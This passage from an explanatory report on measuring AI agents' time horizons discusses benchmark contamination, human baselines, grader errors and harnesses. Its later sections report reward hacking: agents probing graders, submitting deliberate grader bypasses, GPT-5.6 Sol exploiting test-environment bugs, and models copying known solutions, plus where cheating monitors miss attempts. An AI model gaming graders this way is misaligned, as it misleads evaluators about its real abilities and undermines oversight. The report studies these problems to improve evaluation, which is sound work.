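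One of the METR paper's authors estimated how much the original filter had reduced precision. Using 32 of 170 tasks widens the error bars by a factor of √(170/32), or about 2.3. Losing the early models cuts the period covered to a third, which makes the slope about three times less certain. Together these make the error bars about 6.9 times as wide. On the trend since 2024, the 80% interval for when agents reach month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. The private tasks are therefore consistent with METR's main result and with almost any other.

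Kwa and colleagues also ran three models on five recent issues from their internal code. When they used outside contractors' times as the task lengths, the scores were consistent with the main results. This is cleaner evidence, but five issues are too few to rule out a moderate effect of contamination.

### What each defence costs

A *held-out set* stays unpublished, so it can't enter training data through the web. Its designers must write original tasks, which is expensive, and keep track of everyone who sees them. Testing adds another risk, because running a model on its developer's servers sends the tasks to that company. People call an unpublished set *semi-private* if evaluators use it this way. The company may promise not to keep the tasks, but outsiders can't verify that. Evaluators can keep a set fully private only by running the model on their own machines, which most leading developers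 don't allow.

Private tasks may also resemble public ones. ExpertCrowd-SWE checked its tasks for similarity against 93 public datasets. Such a check misses similar tasks outside the datasets searched, and it doesn't prevent a developer from later training on imitations of the tasks.

A *marker string*, also called a canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that designers put in every benchmark file so that developers can remove any document containing it from their training data. This takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers apply the filter. The filter also misses copies without the string, such as a blog post explaining a solution. Markers could not have protected SWE-bench's source material, because the original fixes were online before the benchmark existed. OpenAI also recommends password protection, which blocks automatic collectors but doesn't stop a person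 from sharing the unlocked files.

A model can't have learned an exact task during training if the task was created after the model's training cut-off. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) describes a benchmark built from code changes that were at most six months old when the designers finalized the set. This protection ends when developers train the next generation of models. *SWE-PRBench* therefore recommends testing each model only on changes newer than its own cut-off, but then different models are tested on different tasks.

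Some benchmarks regularly add new tasks. LiveCodeBench collects new programming-contest problems, and SWE-rebench collects new issues from software projects. Chen and colleagues object that such sets remain small and cover a limited range of issues. Difficulty can also change between editions, so a higher score in April than in March may mean only that April's tasks were easier. The method suits short tasks best, because it isn't feasible to write a new set of 40-hour projects, check them and time people on them every month.

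Chen and colleagues disguise old tasks by generating variants of them. They reword the bug report, reorder the code, rewrite parts of it without changing what it does, and rename files and functions consistently. A class called `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translates the names in the agent's commands back to the originals, so the usual tests still work. The researchers keep a rearranged or rewritten version only if the features that worked before still work and the bug is still there.

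The disguise lowered four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Strange names could make any code harder to understand, so Chen and colleagues also disguised SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the models. Scores on those tasks held up, which suggests that the SWE-bench Verified scores fell largely because the code was no longer familiar. But agents needed more steps on the newer tasks when they were disguised, so the disguise does add some work. It also doesn't remove every advantage of memory, because a model that learned the idea behind a repair in training can still apply it under new names.

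Blocking the internet keeps agents from looking up solutions during the test, provided the designers also delete later changes from the repository's history. It doesn't prevent a model from using answers it learned in training. It also removes documentation that a programmer would normally use and makes some tasks impossible, such as HCAST's one-minute task of finding facts on Wikipedia. Designers can instead allow access and inspect the logs, as *SWE Atlas* did by searching all models' tool calls for solution lookups.

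### Private tasks are hard to check

Keeping a benchmark private hides its mistakes as well as its answers. Because SWE-bench Verified is public, anyone can open the `get_annotation` problem and see why its test is unfair. If the benchmark had been private, outsiders would have had to trust OpenAI's account of both the tasks and their faults.

METR keeps most of HCAST private but publishes enough for others to check part of its work. The public portion covers 11 of HCAST's 78 groups of related tasks and includes human time estimates. *Think Fast* (2026) uses this portion. METR also releases its raw results and analysis code. RE-Bench's tasks are public, but METR stores the solutions in compressed files to hinder automatic collection and asks developers not to train on them. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems private but publishes sample problems and model scores.

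Published results let outsiders check the statistics but not the tasks. The HCAST contributor could rerun METR's analysis because the data were public. The data listed 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version. The contributor, who had written the task, could tell that something was wrong with these estimates, but an outsider who saw only the numbers would have assumed that the 18-hour version was harder.

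The unsolved problems in FrontierMath Erdős largely avoid this conflict, since there is no answer to hide. For other benchmarks, designers can let independent reviewers inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or publish tasks when they retire them. Publishing the tasks lets others fully check old results but makes the tasks unsafe for testing later models. The designers then need replacements, and have to time people again to learn how long the new tasks take.

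## Timing people to measure task length

METR measures a task's length in hours of human work, so it has to time people doing the task. A timed attempt by a qualified person is a *human baseline*, and METR calls the people who make them baseliners. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. An agent's time horizon is calculated by comparing the agent's passes and failures with how long each task took people.

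### Who the baseliners are and what they do

The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew the field but were new to the particular task. Someone timed on the backtesting program, for instance, would be seeing that code for the first time.

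METR recruited the people it timed for HCAST, called baseliners, mainly through its employees' professional network, as Witkin points out. 140 people made 563 attempts, or about four each. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task also received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time baseliners spent on it. The fastest person received a further bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

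Each HCAST task has a target score, and a baseliner's attempt succeeds only if it reaches that score. METR holds agents to the same target. People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, compared with 236 of 249 (95%) at the SWAA tasks, which take seconds.

For RE-Bench, METR fixes the length of each task at eight hours instead of measuring how long people take to finish. It sets the passing threshold at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. This suits research problems, which have no clear end because a person could always improve the result a little more. The threshold is also demanding, since about half of the people whose scores set it would miss it if those scores were spread evenly around the average.

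Anyone who copies this procedure also needs a rule about which tools baseliners may use. If they may use an AI assistant, the recorded time reflects both the person and the assistant. Times for the same task will then fall as assistants improve, and results from different years won't be comparable.

### Turning several attempts into one length

METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For n successes with times t₁ to tₙ, the task's length t is

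t = (t₁ × t₂ × … × tₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose five people attempt a task, and three succeed after 4, 6 and 13 hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of those three times, about 6.8 hours. The calculation excludes the two failed attempts, however long they lasted.

The ordinary average of the three times is 7.7 hours. The geometric mean is less sensitive to one slow person. If the slowest successful attempt had taken 26 hours, the ordinary average would rise to 12 hours but the geometric mean only to 8.5. The geometric mean also fits the later time-horizon calculation, which uses the logarithm of task length. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer.

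That 25% gap also gives a rough idea of how much people's times differ. If the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected ordinary average exceeds the expected geometric mean by a factor of e^(σ²(n − 1)/2n), where n is the number of successes per task. With three successes per task, a 25% gap implies that σ is about 0.82, so a typical person is faster or slower than the middle by a factor of about 2.3. The geometric mean of three times is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, so a task recorded as 6.8 hours long could easily be 4 or 11 hours long.

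Dropping the failures is harder to justify than the choice of average. METR drops them because baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. A person who misreads the instructions, for example, hasn't shown that the task takes longer than they spent on it. But other people fail because they need more time than they are willing to spend. If both people who failed in the example stopped after ten hours for that reason, three of the five needed more than ten hours. The median time is then above ten hours, compared with six for the successes alone.

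Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, can include failed attempts. It treats a failure after ten hours as evidence that the person would have needed more than ten. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that including failed human attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's published horizons are therefore probably too low in this respect. The size of the error depends on why people failed, which a benchmark designer can easily learn by asking each person why they stopped.

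METR's professionals succeeded in only about half of their longer attempts, so an agent's 50% success rate may be closer to professional performance than it sounds. An agent's failures lower its measured time horizon, but the calculation leaves out people's failed attempts.

### A newcomer's hours

The recorded length is the time a capable newcomer needs. People who know the code can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on the five issues from METR's own code that they had given to agents, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. At those ratios, an issue that a maintainer fixes in 20 minutes would take a contractor between 1 hour 40 minutes and 6 hours.

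The agents' results fit the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. This makes sense because agents, like the contractors, start without any memory of the project. But with so few issues, the ratio could be quite different for other software.

If the ratio holds elsewhere, an agent with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing work that a maintainer would finish in 7 to 24 minutes. A team that wants to know whether an agent can take over a task should therefore estimate how long a good contractor would need in their first days on the project, because the team's own times would make the agent seem far more capable than it is.

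How long a task takes depends on a person's expertise as well as their familiarity with the code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that specialists in a task's particular field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. METR also acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its baseliners. Readers therefore need to know who was timed to interpret a horizon of "five hours".

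### Tasks that nobody has timed

Kwa and colleagues had no human baselines for 21 of their HCAST tasks and used researchers' estimates instead. METR also has to estimate a task's length when everyone who attempts it fails.

These estimates matter most for long tasks. METR had measured human times for 43% of tasks of eight hours or more in TH1 (6 of 14), but only 16% in TH1.1 (5 of 31), while the best agents were getting closer to being able to complete tasks this long.

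The estimates are rough. Korenblit, a data science student who modelled the errors in METR's times, uses Alexander Barry's figure that about 60% of estimates fall within a factor of three of the measured time. For a task estimated at 12 hours, this means about a 60% chance that the real length is between 4 and 36 hours. Researchers can check an estimate only if somebody has finished the task, and few people have finished the long ones, so estimates for 30-hour tasks could be less accurate than this figure suggests.

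If the errors in the estimated times are independent, they partly cancel out. Korenblit models them with a standard deviation of 1.25 in the natural logarithm of time. Averaged over the 26 long tasks without measured times, the error would then be only about 28% (e^(1.25/√26) ≈ 1.28). But if the estimators share a bias, such as underestimating how long debugging takes, adding more estimated tasks doesn't remove it.

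METR revised its human time estimates for 26 tasks when it released TH1.1. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of about 12 hours shouldn't be taken literally, partly because the times for long tasks are "guesstimated".

The estimates matter even more in TH2, which adds much longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues discuss difficulty estimation and baselining in the first appendix to their November 2026 report. Readers relying on a TH2 horizon can look there for the number of long tasks that at least one person completed and any comparison of estimates with measured times. Without such a comparison, a horizon of several days is partly a judgment about how long people would take.

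Designers who can't pay for full baselines can time people on parts of a project and add up the times, although the total will be too low if much of the work is making the parts fit together. They can also ask several experts for independent estimates, which at least shows how much the experts disagree. Inferring a task's length from how often agents fail it would be circular, though cheaper still, because designers need that length to measure the agents in human time.

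### Errors that shift the level and errors that change the slope

Suppose METR's baseliners are all twice as slow as the people a reader has in mind. Every recorded length is then c = 2 times the length the reader wants, and so is every time horizon. If h is the horizon on the reader's scale and h′ the published one,

log h′ = log h + log c.

On a logarithmic chart, this moves every model up by the same distance. The slope of the trend, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same.

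ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, supports this. METR treats each task's recorded length as exact, although it may come from timing two or three people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the time horizons and the trend. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon on TH1.1 is 320 minutes, that gives a range of 2.3 to 12.3 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

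Random errors in the human times had a smaller effect, widening the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. METR had also found that adding independent noise to the baselines hardly changed its results. One person did the reanalysis, and AI wrote practically all of its code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

A constant error in measured task length still shifts the predicted date at which agents reach a given length. A factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, so at METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, it would shift the date by about eight months. The shift is smaller if the doubling time is shorter.

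The slope changes when the error depends on the task's length. Suppose the recorded length is proportional to the real length raised to a power k. Then

log h′ = log c + k log h,

and the measured doubling time equals the real one divided by k. If k is greater than 1, the recorded lengths are too spread out and progress looks too fast. If k is less than 1, progress looks too slow.

The task lengths in SWE-bench Verified are annotators' estimates of how long a maintainer who knows the code would take. Using these lengths, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suggest that the annotations may underestimate contractors' times most severely for the easier tasks, which would exaggerate the differences in length between tasks and make the doubling time look shorter. To explain the whole gap, two tasks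 whose contractor times differ by a factor of 4 would need annotated times that differ by a factor of about 16. That would be a very large error, so something else may account for part of the gap.

METR expects errors of this kind to have little effect on its long-run trend, because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. The measured horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is about 13.2 doublings. If tasks of around five hours really take half as long as METR recorded, and the times for short tasks are accurate, the horizon doubled only 12.2 times, and the real doubling time is about 8% longer than the measured one.

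Recent trends are more sensitive to this mistake because they span fewer doublings. GPT-4o's horizon on TH1.1 is about five minutes, and Opus 4.5's is only six doublings longer. The same mistake would reduce these six doublings to five, making the real doubling time 20% longer than the measured one. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has raised this concern about the acceleration in 2025. Most long tasks lack baselines, so a consistent mistake in their estimated lengths could make the acceleration look larger or smaller than it was.

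ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder tasks, but couldn't test this without more data from METR. If so, METR recorded shorter times for those tasks than its average baseliner would have needed, and agents have improved faster than the published trend indicates. Leaving out failed attempts may have a similar effect, because the few people who finish a very hard task are likely to be unusually good. A designer can avoid the first problem by assigning people to tasks at random within their field. A designer who gives each person both short and long tasks can also measure that person's speed and correct for it.

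Even if human times were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases in task length wouldn't be equally hard for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human time. The estimated difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of GPT-4 (about 3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (an hour) are on either side of most of this flat range, so some of the growth between them may reflect how tasks are distributed along the human time scale more than how much the models improved.

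### Witkin's criticism of the sample

Witkin thinks the baselines are too weak to support METR's chart. He estimates about three successful baselines per task, many from the same people, and argues that nobody can generalise from so few people in one social network to all software engineers. He also objects that hourly pay rewards slow work.

His estimate is about right. Excluding the SWAA tasks, Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful baselines for 82 timed tasks, or about 3.5 each. That is too few to establish the length of any one task. But a time horizon is estimated from many tasks, so errors that are independent from task to task partly cancel out. This is why the reanalysis found only moderately wider confidence intervals when it included these errors.

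Recruiting from one network is a more serious problem, because timing more people from the same network wouldn't correct it. If METR's contacts are faster than typical engineers, the recorded lengths are too short for typical engineers. The pay could make them longer. If baseliners earn $80 an hour and average four hours on a task, someone who finishes first after three hours earns $240 in wages and $480 in bonuses, or $720. Someone who succeeds after six hours without being the fastest earns $480 in wages and a $160 bonus, or $640. Finishing first earns a larger bonus, but a person who doesn't expect to be first earns another $80 for each extra hour. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

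METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals and doesn't claim that they represent all engineers. It says that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, but it considers its choices reasonable and thinks that applying them consistently mattered most. This is a good defence of the trend if the bias is similar for short and long tasks, but a weaker defence of any particular horizon, which readers will naturally apply to engineers in general.

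Others have defended METR by pointing out that time horizons also grow exponentially on other benchmarks. In a comment at Transformer, Witkin replies that many of those benchmarks use task lengths that annotators guessed, and that AI companies tune their models for all of them. The benchmarks could therefore show the same trend because they share the same faults. Horizons also grew exponentially on SWE-bench Verified, but the doubling time based on annotators' estimates was half that on METR's own tasks, which partly supports him.

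A direct test would recruit a second group of engineers without using METR's network and time them on some of the same tasks, including long ones. If the second group were slower by the same factor on every task, METR's time horizons would change but its doubling time would not. If that factor grew with task length, the doubling time would change too.

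## Grading long work and handling cheating

A time horizon depends as much on whether agents pass or fail each task as on how long the tasks take humans, and graders sometimes pass bad work or fail good work. Both mistakes are harder to avoid on long tasks, because a 100-hour project can have many correct solutions and errors in many places.

### Four kinds of grader

| Grader | Bad work it may pass | Good work it may fail | Cost on long tasks |
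|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Programs that break only in cases the tests don't cover | Correct programs that differ in a detail the tests check | Expensive to write, cheap to run |
| Checkpoints with partial credit | Nearly finished work, if the pass mark is below 100% | Work that reaches the goal without an expected intermediate result | More checks to write, cheap to run |
| Rubric scored by a model | Work that looks right but isn't | Unusual work that the model misjudges | An expert to write the rubric, plus model use for every run |
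| Expert review | Work with faults that the reviewer has no time to find | Sound work that doesn't suit the reviewer's taste | Skilled time for every run |

Designers can catch the worst errors in hidden tests with little effort. Desai and colleagues accept a task for SWE-Marathon only if the reference solution passes and an agent that does nothing fails. But a grader can meet both conditions and still reject a correct program written differently from the reference, or accept a half-finished one. If every test is hidden, the instructions must spell out every detail that the tests check. Most SWE-Marathon tasks therefore include some visible checks that agents can use while they work, and stricter hidden tests determine the grade.

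Li and colleagues used checkpoints to grade 782 runs for the first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. They found that 491 runs (62.8%) earned partial credit that pass/fail grading would not have shown, and 90 of those scored at least 0.75. But checkpoint grading can also pass unfinished work, as only about half of the 50 runs that reached the pass mark of 0.95 had a perfect score.

A model can judge qualities that are hard to test, such as whether a person could use a chat program comfortably. SWE-Marathon takes the lower of the model's grade and the tests' grade, so a program that fails the tests still fails, however highly the model grades it. A good program can also fail if the model grades it too harshly.

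Some work has no practical automatic grader. For example, METR's researchers scored evaluations designed by models themselves, according to Newsroom America. Human grading is hard to scale. If an expert needed two hours to review each of SWE-Marathon's 1,300 runs, the total would be 2,600 hours.

Which errors matter most depends on how often agents succeed. Let s be the real success rate, f the share of bad work that the grader passes, and g the share of good work that it fails. The measured success rate p is then

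p = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f.

On very long tasks, the agent's true success rate, s, is usually low, so wrong passes distort the score more than wrong failures do. If an agent really succeeds 2% of the time and the grader passes 5% of bad work, the agent scores about 7%, and most of its passes are wrong. When s is near 1, wrong failures matter more, because even a perfect agent would average only 1 − g, where g is the share of good work the grader fails.

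### Broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, in which agents add features to existing software, as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). The other 445 tasks didn't get these detailed reviews, so some of them may also be broken.

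Three of the four main faults usually cause good work to fail: tests that check unstated details, instructions that omit a requirement, and instructions that point to the wrong behavior. The fourth, tests that cover too little, lets incomplete work pass. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the process that relied on AI agents applied it to only 4.1%. Designers who use models to check their graders may therefore miss many wrong passes. One possible reason is that a wrong pass, unlike a wrong failure, leaves no error message to investigate.

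The engineers counted about 69 tasks whose main fault was tests that cover too little, and about 180 with one of the faults that make good work fail. If no agent could pass those 180, the highest possible score would be about 75%. But the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is above that limit.

A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 482 tasks remain after removing those the engineers considered broken, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Weak tests can explain at most 69 of these passes. In the rest, the model satisfied requirements that were missing or misleading, perhaps by guessing well or knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because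 some models copied existing solutions.

This makes the benchmark's ceiling hard to determine. The best model scored 80.3%, failing about 144 tasks. It solved anywhere from 70% of the sound tasks, if none of those 144 were broken, to 100%, if all of them were. If a later model scores 85%, the gain could come from better programming or better guessing.

Broken tasks also distort time horizons. Suppose they cause a quarter of correct solutions to be marked as failures at every task length. An agent that correctly solves 67% of tasks then scores 50%, so its published 50% horizon is actually its 67% horizon. Its 80% horizon can't be measured, because no agent can score above 75%. METR cites this sensitivity as one reason it doesn't report a 99% horizon.

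OpenAI's own models compete on SWE-bench Pro, so an independent count would be useful. Estimates of error rates can differ a lot. Epoch AI was confident that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed, but OpenAI's later audit found serious faults in at least 16.4%.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a sound test can pass work that its users would reject. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches as they normally would. The study covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues and 296 patches written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged (accepted into the main version of their code). It didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

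The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had merged all of them. To allow for this, METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, models scored an average of 24 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

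Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% of them all. The maintainers would have merged about 40% of the patches that passed, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as maintainers rejecting roughly half of the passing patches.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones. Maintainers may have recognized some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and judged them more leniently. That would make the models' adjusted scores too low. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made the models look better than they would in ordinary review.

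Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so they shouldn't have passed the tests. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't meant to check. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores, so the maintainers' pickiness about final details doesn't explain the gap.

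Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes on these issues when graded by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. METR is confident that the drop is large but not in the exact figures, because most SWE-bench issues are of similar length. It couldn't determine whether models also improve more slowly when judged by the maintainers' standard.

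The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the rejected patches, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable ones. The study measures how much usable work the models delivered under these conditions, which may be much less than they could deliver with a reviewer's help. The human solutions in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. A project of several thousand lines gives an agent many more places to make mistakes that tests don't cover, so the gap between passing tests and producing acceptable work could be larger for long tasks.

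METR also looked for good patches that had failed the tests, and found them for one of 27 issues. This result is reassuring but imprecise. Even if the 27 issues were a random sample, which they weren't, the real rate could be as high as 19%.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a passing grade without doing the intended work, unlike the wrong passes described so far, in which the agent tried to do the work and fell short. For example, if a grader accepts any report longer than 2,000 words, an agent can pass by repeating one paragraph, even though nobody can use the report.

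Long tasks give agents more time and opportunities to find such shortcuts. To count attempts in SWE-Marathon, Desai and colleagues had a model analyze the logs and grading results of all 1,300 runs and give each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. In 13.8% of runs, the score was 0.3 or more, which means that the agent took at least one step toward a shortcut, such as probing the grader for weaknesses. In 132 runs (10.2%), the agent submitted work that contained a deliberate attempt to bypass the grader, but none of these runs passed.

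The rate depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 handed in such work in 26% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. Desai and colleagues classified the causes of 42 of GPT-5.5's failures in one harness, and 24 involved reward hacking. The model may have been able to do some of those tasks properly, so its low score reflects its behavior as well as its ability.

SWE-Marathon has checks at three stages:

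- Before accepting a task, the designers run automatic checks and have an agent search for ways to pass without doing the work. They repair any weakness it finds and test the task again.
- During the run, the software restricts network access where a task requires it and watches for forbidden actions.
- After the run, a model inspects the finished product on tasks where tests can't judge its quality.

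The finding that no cheating attempt succeeded is weaker than it sounds, because the model that looked for cheating could see the grading results, which made attempts the grader had already caught easier to identify. An attempt that fooled the grader and left no obvious trace could escape both the grader and the model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how many attempts they missed, and they treat their rates as lower bounds. Their results show that the checks stop many attempts, but not that every passing run was free of cheating.

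Long runs produce too much text for people to read in full. The models in SWE-Marathon wrote nearly 150,000 tokens per run on average, roughly the length of a long book, not counting the output of their commands. METR uses models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

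METR normally changes the score of a cheating run to a failure. The choice makes little difference if such runs are rare, but METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In June 2026, it published the model's 50% time horizon on the TH1.1 suite under three rules:

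| Cheating runs count as | 50% time horizon (95% confidence interval) | Question this answers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | How long are the tasks that the model completes in the intended way half the time? |
| Nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | How long are the tasks that it completes half the time when it doesn't cheat? |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | How long are the tasks on which it gets a passing grade half the time by any means? |

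Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times. It solves the task three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% (three of six) if METR discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

Counting cheating as failure is useful for measuring how often a model will do the work as asked. But it can underestimate ability, because an agent that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. This matters when assessing danger, since a later version of the model, or the same model with different instructions, might solve it honestly. The rule also depends on METR detecting the cheating, because every undetected case counts as a success and makes the estimated time horizon too long.

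Discarding the cheating runs changes the sample. If an agent cheats mostly when it can't find an honest solution, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding runs also left METR with no results for several long tasks that were especially informative about the model's horizon. That explains why the interval is so wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

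Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the model's result at nearly seven full-time work weeks when cheating counts as success. This figure shows how misleading the benchmark would be if nobody checked the runs. It is not evidence that the model can do seven weeks of software work.

METR calls none of the three figures a robust measurement. Two of them, 71 and 270 hours, are far above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers this suite unreliable. The third, 11.3 hours, is below that limit, but its interval extends to 40 hours, and it depends on which runs METR identified as cheating. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording might have changed the result even if the model's ability was the same.

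The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If time horizons double every four months, the choice of rule can shift the result by about a year and a half of progress. The factor of 24 is also much larger than the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for systematic errors in human times.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but the trend can't count as evidence that the model followed the trend. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says this review didn't change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

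METR could get a better measurement by fixing the weaknesses the model exploited, stating plainly which methods are forbidden, and running those tasks again. If the model then solved them without cheating, the 11.3-hour figure was too low. If it failed, that figure was about right. If it found another shortcut, METR would at least know that unclear instructions weren't the cause.

### What a published score should disclose

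A benchmark's designers should publish the grader's error rates for passes and failures separately. They can estimate these rates by having experts check a random sample of each. If 5 of 50 sampled passes are wrong, the estimated error rate for passes is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. The sample should include long tasks, where a few wrong passes can be a large share of all passes.

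Readers also need to know what share of runs someone reviewed for cheating and how the designers chose those runs. Reviewing only flagged runs doesn't show how much cheating the flags missed. Reviewing a random sample of passing runs that weren't flagged would give an estimate. When a model does the reviewing, as in SWE-Marathon, the designers should also report how often it agrees with people who review the same runs.

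Finally, evaluators should report a score together with how they defined cheating, what they told agents about it, and the result under each way of counting it. The counting rule matters little if a model's horizon is 10 hours when cheating counts as failure and 11 hours when it counts as success. But if the figures are 11.3 and 270 hours, a headline that gives only one of them mostly reflects the evaluator's choice of rule.

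## Running the agent: harness, budget and repeated attempts

A score depends on the harness and the budget as well as the model. The same model can score much higher in a different harness or with more tokens, and an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Published results therefore need to include the model, harness, budget and number of attempts.

### When the harness makes little difference

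METR compared two sets of evaluation software when it moved from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. METR ran five models on the same TH1 tasks under both:

| Model | 50% time horizon, Vivaria | 50% time horizon, Inspect | Significant difference in average task score? |
|---|---|---|---|
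| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | Yes, Vivaria higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | No |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | Yes, Vivaria higher |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | No |

The last column comes from a paired test, which compares each model's two scores task by task. A hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out, and the test can detect differences too small to show up in the time horizons. Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by 42 minutes without a significant difference in its scores, so a change of that size can be noise. METR thinks Vivaria's harness and prompts suited GPT-4o and o3 slightly better. On the enlarged suite, o3's horizon was almost the same under both setups (116 and 119 minutes).

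METR (2026) also tested whether its own harnesses were lowering models' results. It normally uses ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and sees the result, or Triframe, which generates several possible actions, has the model rate them and executes the best one. It compared these with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers and have tuned to their own models. Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (recalculations on randomly resampled results). GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

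One possible reason is that people use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. Some recorded failures were scoring errors, in which the code rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR found these errors by reading the logs of tasks on which the commercial harnesses did much worse, and corrected the scores. Otherwise, the errors would have been mistaken for an effect of the harness.

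METR now chooses a harness for each model using a small set of development tasks, then runs the model on separate test tasks. Choosing the harness with the best test score instead would favor lucky runs. Because METR picks a harness that suits each model, the models compared on its chart may have used different harnesses.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Harness effects can be much larger. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues conclude from Holistic Agent Leaderboard data that the harness sometimes matters nearly as much as the model.

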